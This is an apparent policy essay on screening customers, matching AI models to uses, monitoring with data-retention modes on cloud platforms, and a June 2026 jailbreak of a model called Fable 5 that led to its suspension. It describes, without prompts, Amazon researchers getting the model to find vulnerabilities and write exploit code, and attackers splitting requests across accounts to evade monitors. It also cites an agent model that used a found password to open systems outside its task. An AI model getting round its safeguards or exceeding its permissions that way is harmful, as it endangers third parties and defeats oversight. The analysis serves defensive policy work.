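Even a very accurate check will mostly flag innocent people if few customers are malicious. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to people who intend serious harm, and its screening detects 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 19 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
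|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 19 | About 1,000 | About 1,019 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 98,980 | About 98,981 |

The platform catches 19 of the 20, which looks impressive. But among the flagged accounts, the malicious share is only

19 ÷ (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%.

If the platform closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than 50 innocent customers for each malicious one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% for the two groups to be equal in size.

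A flag should therefore start a review. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each account, the whole list takes about 510 hours. If reviewers correctly identify 90% of the malicious accounts on the list and wrongly reject 5% of the innocent ones, the platform would close about 17 malicious accounts and 50 innocent ones. That is a large improvement, but it depends on reviewers using new evidence, because someone who only looks at the same suspicious address again will tend to repeat the first mistake.

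The platform could also check fewer people. Suppose only 1,000 of its customers apply for a restricted cyber model, and all 20 malicious ones are among them because that is the model they want. The same first check would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag about 10 legitimate customers. Roughly two-thirds of the flags would then be correct, although the check is no more accurate. This is a strong argument for reserving the hardest questions for the most dangerous models.

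Malicious customers who lose an account may open another under a different name, so closing 19 accounts doesn't necessarily stop 19 people.

### What screening costs

Screening requires every honest customer to give up some privacy. A platform that collects passports and selfies creates a store of documents that thieves may want to steal and that its staff or a government may later want to use for other purposes. Anonymity also matters to some legitimate users. A group that investigates state surveillance may have good reasons not to tell a cloud company who its researchers are. A platform can reduce the risk by having a specialist check the document, report only whether it passed, and delete the copy. It can't remove the risk entirely, because it needs to keep enough information to recognise a banned customer who returns.

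Screening costs small firms proportionally more. If the paperwork takes $500 of staff time, an insurer spending $1 million a year on Claude will hardly notice, but a start-up spending $1,000 will pay half as much again. New companies also have no track record, and their founders may come from countries whose documents an automated system reads badly. Small organizations lose the most if restricted cyber models go only to well-known companies, because a small hospital also faces attackers and has fewer engineers to stop them. Platforms could let such customers qualify through a trusted sponsor, such as a national cybersecurity agency or a larger security company that already has access.

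Some rejected customers will switch to an open model, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese laboratory Knowledge Atlas (z.ai) used the US restriction on Anthropic in June to promote this alternative. Its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after it released its open GLM-5.2 model, Fortune (2026) reported. The rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't prove that customers switched, but developers of open models have an obvious incentive to court rejected customers. Once a customer runs a model on its own computers, no platform can warn it about a new fault or cut off its access.

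This objection is strongest when an open model can do the same harm. Requiring a passport to summarise text with Claude accomplishes little, since many free models can do the same task. Restrictions are more useful for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, as long as open models can't match it. Platforms should revisit their restrictions as open models improve, and drop those that only inconvenience honest customers.

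People try to misuse frontier AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The report is weaker evidence that screening customers would have stopped these operations, because the people involved already had access to Claude.

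Screening can help even when it doesn't block a customer. Heim and colleagues point out that records linking computing use to real people help investigators after an incident. Records of model access can help in the same way, and a customer who has given a verified name has more to lose by misusing the model. Accurate contact details also let a platform warn honest customers when it finds a fault.

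A light check of registration, owners and sanctions status should be enough for the insurer that only summarises claim files. The full procedure makes sense for an applicant like Harbour Risk once it asks for a restricted cyber model. If the reseller rejects the applicant, it should normally say which check the applicant failed and accept better evidence, unless the explanation would help someone evade the check. In the illustration above, about three-quarters of the customers rejected had done nothing wrong, even after a human review.

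## Matching the model to the customer's use

An honest customer can pass every identity and ownership check and still buy a model that is wrong for the job. Stockbrokers have the same problem with investments, and securities law has long required them to consider whether a product suits the buyer. A careful seller of AI models could base its questions to customers on those rules.

### How securities law does it

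| Rule | What triggers it | What the seller assesses | Professional or institutional customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 (US) | A recommendation | The product, the customer and the series of trades | The seller can skip the customer part on certain conditions |
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | A recommendation to an individual for personal purposes | The same, plus costs and the seller's own conflicts | Outside the rule if they are companies |
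| MiFID II suitability (EU) | Personal advice, or managing a portfolio | Knowledge, finances and objectives | The seller may assume knowledge and experience |
| MiFID II appropriateness (EU) | A sale without advice, except for some simple products | Knowledge and experience | The seller may assume both |
| MiFID II target market (EU) | A decision to offer the product | Which groups of customers it fits | The target market states which types of client it includes |

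American brokers follow FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, which imposes three duties that they can't disclaim. Reasonable-basis suitability requires a broker to study a product well enough to understand its risks and rewards, and to reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. Customer-specific suitability concerns the buyer, including her age, finances, experience, goals and willingness to lose money. Quantitative suitability concerns whether a series of trades is excessive, perhaps because fees are draining the account, even though each trade may be sensible alone.

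A firm needs more than a committee's approval of its products to meet the first duty. Under FINRA's guidance, a broker who recommends an approved product without understanding it can still break the rule, even if the product suits some investors.

Like the duty to investigate private offerings, Rule 2111 applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. FINRA has no fixed definition of a recommendation and looks at the facts of each case. Advising a customer to buy shares with borrowed money is a recommendation, but giving her a brochure that explains the risks and benefits of borrowing to invest generally isn't. A broker who trades on a customer's behalf without telling her has implicitly recommended those trades.

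Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to retail customers. Cases under the older rule had already established that brokers couldn't put their own interests first. The regulation, which appears in full in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, makes that explicit. It requires brokers to disclose conflicts of interest in writing and to consider a recommendation's cost as well as its risks and rewards. Firms must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward staff for selling specific securities within a limited period.

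A retail customer is a person who uses the advice mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so recommendations to companies stay under Rule 2111. For a bank, an insurer or any customer with at least $50 million in assets, the broker can skip the customer-specific part of the check if it reasonably believes the customer can judge the risks and the customer confirms it is using its own judgment. Even a large institution may understand investments in general but not a particular type, and the broker then owes it the full check.

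MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, has one test for advice and another for sales without advice. An adviser must ask about the client's knowledge, objectives and finances, including her ability to bear losses. A firm that sells without advice must assess only "appropriateness", by asking about her knowledge and experience. If the product looks wrong for the client, or she won't answer, the firm has to warn her but doesn't have to refuse the sale. The firm can skip even this test when a client asks on her own initiative for a simple product such as ordinary listed shares, as long as it tells her that it isn't checking and manages its conflicts of interest.

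An article of the accompanying regulation, *Assessment of appropriateness and related record-keeping obligations*, allows a firm to assume that professional clients have the necessary knowledge and experience.

The target-market rules apply earlier, when a firm decides what to sell. The manufacturer describes the clients who should buy a product by type, knowledge, ability to bear losses, risk tolerance and objectives. The distributor then defines its own, more concrete target market from what it knows about its clients. Under ESMA's guidelines on product governance, it must consider how well the manufacturer's description fits those clients before relying on it. If a product will never suit them, the distributor shouldn't offer it.

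Under a reform package that EU institutions agreed in December 2025, financial advisers who recommend diversified, simple and cost-efficient products will no longer have to assess a client's knowledge, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. A similar approach would make sense for AI, where a full check on every customer who wants to summarise emails would waste time.

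### What the law asks of AI sellers

The EU AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier models don't require intermediaries to check whether a model suits a customer's use. The AI Act leaves much of the matching to the customer. From December 2027, a company that uses a high-risk system in one of the Annex III areas must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

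American sales law comes closer with the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs a product for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose it. An insurer that asks a reseller which model handles conflicting policies, and buys the one it suggests, would have most of the facts it needs for a claim. But the warranty covers goods, which a hosted model may not be. Sellers can also exclude it in writing, as software and cloud contracts commonly do, whereas brokers can't exclude their suitability duty that way.

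The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover some cases where an AI model doesn't suit the customer's use, through its rules on defects and warnings. It would help less when the AI model works as described and comes with good warnings, but the customer still shouldn't use it for the task.

### Five questions to ask

A model seller could borrow from these rules by asking who the developer intended the model for, what the customer wants it to do, what it will be able to read and change, who will supervise it, and who would be harmed if it fails.

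A description of the intended market is useful only if it excludes somebody. "Businesses that want to be more productive" covers every customer. For an agent model, a developer might write "teams that can keep agents away from live systems during testing", and advise against letting the model change medical records or payments unsupervised. The seller would then compare its customers with this guidance.

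To do that well, the seller may need to see the developer's reasons. When ESMA consulted on its guidelines, some firms objected that business secrecy made it hard for manufacturers to share their internal analyses. AI developers would probably make the same objection. ESMA still expects distributors of complex products to decide whether they need to see the analyses. If a manufacturer is outside the product-governance rules and the distributor can't get enough information about its product, the distributor should not offer it. A reseller could likewise decline to offer a model if the developer won't share enough information about it.

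The customer's task has to be specific enough to test, such as "move outpatient appointments when a doctor is ill" rather than "improve patient administration".

Permissions often matter more than the choice of model. If a model can only read documents, its mistakes do damage only when a person acts on them, but a model with a login to the payments system can act on them itself. Quantitative suitability is useful here because permissions add up. A company might have one agent that registers suppliers, another that approves invoices and a third that pays them. Each looks reasonable on its own application form, but together they could pay a fake supplier without any person noticing.

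A customer who promises human supervision should explain who will do it and how much time they will have for each decision.

Capacity to absorb failure is harder to translate, because when a hospital's agent makes a mistake, the person harmed is a patient who never agreed to the risk. A rich hospital can pay more compensation, but that doesn't undo an injury. The seller should therefore ask how soon anyone would notice a mistake and whether they could reverse it.

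### The same agent for two customers

Suppose a hospital group and a software firm both ask the Dublin reseller for its agent model, the one that sometimes used a password it had found to open a system outside its task. Each plans 800,000 runs a year.

| Question | Hospital group | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the intended market? | Doubtful; it has never run an agent | Yes; it has tested agents in isolation for a year |
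| What is the task? | Summarise referral letters, book appointments, update medication lists | Find and fix bugs |
| What can the agent reach? | Live patient records and the booking system | A separate copy of the code, with no live passwords |
| Who supervises? | One clerk | An engineer, who reviews every change before release |
| What if it fails? | A patient may get the wrong drug | The firm deletes the copy and starts again |

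At the rate the reseller's customers reported, one event in 4,000 runs, each buyer could expect

800,000 ÷ 4,000 = 200

events a year, or anywhere from about 40 to 570 given how uncertain that rate is. The reported events also happened during a different kind of work.

At the software firm, the agent would have little to break into. If each event took an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, the firm would spend $20,000 a year, which it can weigh against the time the agent saves. At the hospital group, an event might take the agent into the pharmacy system. If one in 200 events led to a patient taking the wrong drug, that would be one patient a year.

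The hospital group's clerk wouldn't prevent much of this, because about 2,200 runs a day leaves about 13 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Spending two minutes on each run would take about nine clerks.

The reseller can sell the model to the software firm as requested, along with the notice about passwords. If the firm later wants the agent to release code directly to its customers' servers, the reseller should ask the questions again and probably add conditions, such as an engineer's approval for each release.

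The hospital group has really made three requests. The reseller should refuse to supply the agent for updating medication lists, because the harm could be severe and the supervision isn't credible. It can sell the agent for booking appointments if the hospital group takes the precautions in the notice and starts in one clinic. A person should also approve any change to an urgent referral, since a missed cancer appointment is much harder to fix than a missed eye test.

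For the referral letters, the reseller should offer a model that can't use other software. This model is "weaker" only in that it can do less. The reseller should check that it reads letters at least as well as the original model, because a cheaper model that reads them badly would replace a rare security problem with frequent medical errors.

If the hospital group replies that it has $2 billion in assets and a legal department, and will judge the risks for itself, the reseller shouldn't accept that answer. A broker might be able to accept it for ordinary shares, but the group's wealth is no evidence that its staff can run an agent safely, and the group can't accept the risk on its patients' behalf. It also isn't enough to copy the appropriateness test and sell the model to the group with a warning, because its patients would still bear the risk.

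How capable a model the reseller supplies should depend on what the customer will use it for, not on whether the customer is a hospital or a software firm. If the hospital group wanted the agent to sort emails from cafeteria suppliers and the software firm wanted it to send updates straight to infusion pumps in use on wards, the reseller should supply the hospital group and refuse the software firm.

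### Where the comparison is weak

An adviser can look up how far a fund's price fell in past crises, but no similar record exists for a model. A model's failure rate depends on the task, so a rate measured on insurance claims may be useless for medication lists. This is a good reason to distrust any seller that rates a model "4 out of 7" for risk. The missing record matters less for the five questions, since the reseller could see that the hospital group's plan was dangerous before doing any arithmetic. One clerk would have been too few even if the assumed failure rate had been off by a factor of five.

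Customers also expect advice from brokers, who work under a regulator, whereas a business that opens a cloud account mostly expects the service to work. If sellers of models owed a duty whenever they recommended one, some would tell their engineers to stop giving recommendations, and small customers would lose the help they most need. I think this is the best argument against copying Rule 2111.

A rule like that would also miss most sales, because customers can switch on a model from a catalogue without talking to anyone, and FINRA doesn't ordinarily treat marketing material as a recommendation. A sales engineer who told the insurer to use a particular model would probably be making a recommendation. A routing service that chooses the model for each request comes close to making one, because its choice is similar to a broker picking trades for a customer.

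Target-market rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on personal advice. The distributor decides how to treat groups of customers before any of them arrives. ESMA suggests, for example, that a broker could keep a complex product off the prominent pages of its website, or show it only to clients who ask for it. It also expects more care when a distributor has a significant conflict of interest, such as selling products issued by its own group. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic create a similar conflict.

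A cloud platform could apply this without talking to customers. It could let every customer use an agent model in an isolated test area, and ask the five questions only when someone connects the agent to a live system. Waiting until then would also help because a model is a general tool and customers change how they use it. A company that bought a model in March to summarise reports may give it a payments login in June, so a check at purchase would miss the risky decision.

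But a target market describes a group. It can separate hospitals that want live access to records from those that don't, but not a well-run hospital from a careless one. Someone still has to assess each customer who wants the most dangerous permissions.

### How the questions turn into a form

Even where the law requires these checks, some firms treat them as paperwork. ESMA (2022) reported that firms generally defined target markets, but some did so as a "formalistic exercise", with vague terms and too little detail. The definitions also didn't always affect how firms sold the product.

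American brokers found a different shortcut in the "Institutional Suitability Certificates" that some vendors marketed. A large customer could sign one to confirm that it was using its own judgment. Some of these certificates had no question about the customer's experience with particular types of investment. FINRA warned that the certificates didn't guarantee brokers protection, and that documentation alone doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable.

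An AI reseller could use a similar form to ask whether the customer understands that AI makes mistakes, whether a person will supervise it, and whether the customer's tolerance for risk is low, medium or high. Because a clerk will supervise the agent, the hospital group could honestly answer yes, yes and medium, and it would then get the agent with full access to patient records.

A more detailed form can fail too, if the person helping the customer earns a commission. Suppose the hospital group first writes that the agent will update medication lists without review, and the system blocks the sale. The salesperson suggests "staff will oversee updates", the system approves, and the reseller keeps only the second answer. Financial regulators have a similar concern. In 2024 and 2025, national authorities examined how firms handle clients' preferences for sustainable investments (ESMA, 2026).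 Some firms had recorded only the client's final preferences, according to a summary of the findings reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. A reader of such a record couldn't tell whether a salesperson had prompted the client to change her preferences.

The reseller can make this harder by keeping every version of the answers and recording the reason for each change. It can also ask for facts instead of assurances: the supervisor's name, the number of decisions that person will review each day, and the systems the agent can open. It shouldn't pay staff a bonus for selling a particular model in the month it launches. Regulation Best Interest already bans this kind of incentive for securities.

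The reseller should also count how often customers' answers change what it sells them. If all 500 customers who complete the form get the model and permissions they first asked for, the form probably isn't affecting any decisions. The reseller could then phone the ten customers with the widest permissions and ask each named supervisor how many of the agent's actions they rejected last week.

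## Monitoring use after the sale

A customer that passes every check before the sale can still become dangerous later, for example if someone steals its access key or one of its agents starts doing things nobody asked for. The laws covered so far don't generally require a platform that only hosts a model to watch for this, so most monitoring depends on developers' terms and the platforms' own policies.

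For some of the most powerful models, those terms now include safety retention, which is the storage of customers' prompts and outputs for a fixed time so that software or staff can check them for misuse. Customers dislike it because the prompts contain material such as our insurer's claim files. On Amazon Bedrock, the right to read those files passed from Anthropic to Amazon within three months in 2026.

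### Why single requests look harmless

Suppose a thief steals the insurer's key and uses Claude to attack a hospital. He asks which services usually run on a hospital network, then how to identify the version of one, then for a script that tries a list of passwords. A security engineer might make any of these requests. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern.

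A rough calculation shows how much depends on connecting the requests. Say that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that each suspicious request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds that the sender is an attacker after *n* requests are

2ⁿ ÷ 9,999.

After one request, the chance is about 0.02%, and nobody would investigate. After 15, it is 77%. But if the thief spreads the 15 requests over five accounts and nobody connects them, each account shows only three, and the chance for each is back below 0.1%. (Requests within one task aren't really independent, so the true chance would climb more slowly.)

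Attackers already work across sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Until June 2026, Anthropic could see very little of how customers used its models on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as it stood on 3 June, described a fully automated system. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of harm, scored the prompts and outputs, and AWS stored neither. AWS used the scores to look for recurring behaviour and might share them, but not the text, with model developers. Anthropic might therefore have learned that cyber flags were rising, but it could not have told whether a thief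 or an insurer's security team testing its own network had triggered them.

### The June launch and its critics

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use them on Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share`, which allowed AWS to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. The console had no button for this setting, so customers had to send a command. AWS told customers that Anthropic also required human review.

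InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that Anthropic applied the same policy on every platform that offered the two models. Anthropic predicted in a report, quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

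The next day, cloud security researcher Chris Farris criticized the launch in a detailed article for Securosis (2026). He argued that companies had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data, and that AWS had now abandoned that neutral position. He also objected that security teams got no warning, and that AWS published the control for blocking the new setting across an organization only after the launch. He added that anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account, and that the change might not appear in the logs security teams normally watch.

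AWS's warning that data would leave its security boundary also conflicted with Anthropic's support page, which placed the data in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggested both could be true if Anthropic's software and reviewers read text stored on Amazon's computers. Either way, customers had paperwork to do because Anthropic had become a sub-processor, a firm that handles personal data for the company the customer hired. InfoQ found a customer with health data asking whether it would need a privacy contract with Anthropic in addition to the one it had with AWS.

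Farris overstated the loss of neutrality. The new policy didn't apply to older Claude models, and AWS disclosed the sharing in its launch post and required customers to opt in. His complaint about the lack of warning is harder to answer, since AWS could have published the controls a week earlier. He also asked how customers would find out if a model they already used changed its retention rules. The obvious place to look is AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, but as of 24 August it listed corrections to sample code and had no entry for the retention settings that AWS introduced in June.

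AWS withdrew both models on 12 June, for reasons covered in the next section, and Fable 5 later returned. AWS launched Fable 5.1 in September under a different arrangement, in which Amazon's own staff did the human review and Anthropic didn't receive the text. By 23 October, AWS's *Data retention* page stated that Bedrock did not share customers' content with any developer. This met Farris's main objection, though AWS's documentation doesn't explain the change.

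### The four retention modes

Bedrock now has four retention modes, which AWS ranks from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer permits | Who may read the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | No storage and no sharing | Nobody, because AWS stores nothing |
| `default` | Whatever retention the model normally requires, which may include storage by AWS for safety | AWS, but not the developer |
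| `aws_review` | Storage for up to 30 days, with human review if the developer requires it | AWS staff, but not the developer |
| `provider_data_share` | Originally, sharing with the developer; now the same handling as `aws_review` | In June, Anthropic; now only AWS |

Each model on Bedrock has a minimum data retention mode, and Bedrock returns an error if the customer's mode is below it. The model's minimum determines what AWS keeps, even if the customer has permitted more. The 23 November version of AWS's *Data retention* page gives two examples. Claude Opus 4.8 allows `none`, so AWS keeps nothing from it even if the customer has chosen `aws_review`. Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, requires `aws_review`, so a customer on `none` or `default` can't use it.

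Customers can choose a mode for a single project or for a whole account in one region. Bedrock uses the project's mode unless it is set to `inherit`, a fifth value that leaves the decision to the next level. It then uses the account's mode, or the model's own default if the account is also set to `inherit`. An insurer that wants Fable only for fraud investigations could therefore set the project for those investigations to `aws_review` and the rest of the account to `none`.

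That works on only one of the two endpoints, the web addresses that receive requests from customers' software. Since August, AWS has recommended the other endpoint for new applications. On that one, the insurer must either change the mode for its whole account in that region or open a separate account for the fraud team. Changing the mode would not affect how AWS treats the insurer's other models, but any team in the account could send files to Fable unless the insurer added its own restrictions.

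A company can also mistakenly believe that zero retention is on. It can adopt a policy that forbids its staff to choose any mode except `none`, but new accounts start at `inherit`, and the policy doesn't change them. An administrator also has to set `none` in each account, according to AWS's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization*. The setting covers one region at a time, so an insurer that sets it in Frankfurt still has to set it in Virginia.

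Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June don't have to change anything. AWS reasons that anyone who let it share text with a developer has also let AWS read that text. This isn't true of every customer, since a retailer that competes with Amazon might have accepted Anthropic's reviewers and still object to Amazon's. AWS also says it does not support sharing "today". If sharing returned, customers still on the old mode would already have agreed to it, so it makes sense to switch to `aws_review` now.

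### OpenAI's models and exempt enterprises

AWS keeps much less data from OpenAI's models than from Fable 5 and 5.1. In the 4 November version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS commits to keeping only the requests that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and to analysing them automatically. Eligible customers can ask for zero retention. This rule doesn't cover OpenAI's open models. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever the classifier flags. However, the *Data retention* page allows AWS to review "any request" to Fable, so a customer with confidential files should ask AWS which wording applies.

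Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 requests a day and the classifier flags one in 1,000. Over 30 days, AWS would hold 300 of those requests if the insurer used an OpenAI model, or all 300,000 if it used Fable. The larger store helps with an attack like the thief's, where the first 14 requests look innocent and the fifteenth doesn't. AWS can review the earlier requests on Fable, but would already have discarded them on an OpenAI model. With Fable, though, AWS also holds a month of claim files, nearly all from honest work.

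Some large customers are exempt from data retention for now. Anthropic and AWS have built a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention while the companies prepared it. AWS explained in September that the exemption covers only internal use and runs through 31 December 2026. After that, AWS planned to keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, with the option of storing it in the customer's own cloud account.

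The arrangements have since changed, but the end date may not have. In October, AWS referred customers who wanted zero retention for Claude to Anthropic, which decided who was eligible. By 23 November, AWS had tied zero retention to the new program and told customers to ask its own account teams. AWS didn't repeat the end date on that page, but this is weak evidence that it has dropped the date. A customer that relies on the exemption should ask AWS to confirm in writing what happens on 1 January.

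An early version of the program became available on 23 November. Customers must keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, although companies often describe the program as zero retention, but they can keep them in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Software scans the stored text for patterns across requests. When it finds one, it sends the customer a case file that contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data, Metz reports. No one at Anthropic or the cloud platform reads the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for the program, but customers pay for the storage. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* application form says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

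### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

AWS (2026) explained at the launch of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever customers buy the model, because Anthropic classes it as a Covered Model. The three clouds therefore differ more in who handles the retained data than in what data must be kept.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
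|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic requires for Fable | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | The same | The same |
| Who may read flagged text on standard terms | AWS staff | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement of the program | Not specified there either |
| Who runs the scans for customers in the program | AWS | Google | Nobody yet; support is "coming soon" |
| Where those customers can store the text | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage, once support arrives |
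| Who can join | Customers that pass an eligibility check | The same | The same, once support arrives |

Bedrock's rule on human review may not apply on Google Cloud or Foundry. On Foundry, this also depends on whether Anthropic hosts the version the buyer chose. If it does, prompts already pass through Anthropic's computers, so the separation from the developer that Bedrock's customers wanted to protect doesn't exist.

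Google's zero-retention option for OpenAI's models leaves less data for anyone to monitor. OpenAI began offering zero retention for its most advanced models in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them. If that works, a developer could know as little about how its model is used on its own service as on another company's cloud.

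### Who should read the flagged requests

The June arrangement had the most potential for catching attacks, because Anthropic could in principle combine what it saw on Bedrock, Google Cloud and its own service. If the thief splits his 15 requests equally among the three, each operator sees five and would put the chance of an attack at 0.3%, whereas someone who saw all 15 would put it at 77%.

Thirty days of records wouldn't catch everyone either, because a thief who sends one request a week would never have more than five on record at once. Anthropic argues that it needs to keep data for "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out, it hasn't explained why that should be 30 days. It also hasn't disclosed how much traffic the new program's software examines at a time.

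AWS has some advantages as a reviewer. It can see a customer's logins, bills and other cloud services, so it may notice when someone in a new country uses the insurer's key while the same account starts renting dozens of servers. It also knows something about the model. Its red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

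AWS is worse placed to recognise a fault in the model itself. The agent described earlier, which found a password in a file and used it to open a payments database, could look to an AWS reviewer like a thief with a stolen key, a customer testing its own security or a model exceeding its instructions. Anthropic's engineers could compare the incident with their own test results and similar cases elsewhere, and could change the model. AWS can email the account holder for an explanation and suspend access if nobody replies. If a reseller administers the account, the email may go to the reseller. An honest customer could then lose its service because of the model's fault, and Anthropic might never hear of it.

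AWS could avoid much of this without giving Anthropic the customer's text. Within a day or two, it could send Anthropic a report that describes the behaviour using invented data and gives the model version and the number of accounts affected. The AI Act doesn't require a host to report such findings, so the agreement between AWS and Anthropic would have to require it.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards protects confidentiality best, because only the customer's staff need to read the text. It therefore works well when a thief has stolen a bank's key, but badly when the attacker is the customer or the employee who receives the alerts. Anthropic's own alert helps, but without the text the company can do little more than ask the customer what happened. Checking customers' eligibility before they join reduces this risk. Customers also need to protect the stored prompts, since a thief with broader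 access to their cloud accounts might read or delete them. Storing the prompts in a separate account, with keys that few employees hold, would make that harder.

The weak point of AWS's current arrangement is that outsiders have few ways to check how well it works. AWS stores the text, runs the scans, supplies the reviewers and decides whom to suspend. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a similar point about AI agents in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). She argued that customers still need ways to test whether security controls work when one provider supplies both the controls and the infrastructure. AWS could start by publishing a dated record of every change to its retention rules, and yearly counts of the flagged requests its staff read and the problems they reported to developers.

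For most business customers, review by AWS is a reasonable compromise if AWS also reports faults to the developer. Someone other than the customer then reviews flagged text, and the developer doesn't have to see it. The case for letting the developer read flagged text is strongest for restricted cyber models such as Mythos, because a missed attack could hurt people outside the contract and customers have already accepted closer checks.

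A bank or hospital group with strict confidentiality duties has good reason to prefer the new program, but only if it has people to answer the alerts. If an alert arrives at six on Friday evening and nobody reads it until eight on Monday morning, a thief with the customer's key has 62 hours to use it. The contract should name someone who will respond at weekends and allow the platform to suspend the key if that person doesn't respond.

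## Acting on a risk discovered after release

Testing and monitoring sometimes uncover a flaw in a model that customers already rely on. The firm that finds it has to decide whom to tell and whether to keep selling the model. Amazon faced both decisions in June 2026, when its researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of the launch. The US government then restricted who could use the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer for 18 days.

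### The Fable 5 case, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable has classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos lacks them, and only a small group of approved customers could use it. AWS sold Fable through Bedrock and a second service, Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

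That week, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to the general description in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. This account comes from the company whose safeguards failed. Publicly, Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share those discussions.

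*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw, but gives no source or time. Accounts of how the government found out rely almost entirely on unnamed sources, who disagree. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They said the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' sources say Amazon called officials that night to share a report. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

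All three accounts could be true if there were several conversations. The differences between them matter because answering a government's question is a different choice from volunteering a report on a business partner. At least five companies besides Amazon raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

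David Sacks, a White House adviser, has said publicly that on Friday 12 June the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

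AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). APIYI (2026), a reseller that got Fable through AWS, posted its own notice at 10:25 p.m. Washington time, directing customers to Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which still worked. The suspension therefore passed from the developer to the platform to a reseller in one evening.

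Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese firm Classmethod, confirmed that Fable was working on Bedrock on 1 July.

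Sacks had described the source of the finding only as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Gold reported for CNN that the partner was Amazon (*White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic confirmed part of this in a post on 30 June, stating that Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Accounts of the phone calls still rely on unnamed sources.

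### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak worked but denied that it was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night of the order, the company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

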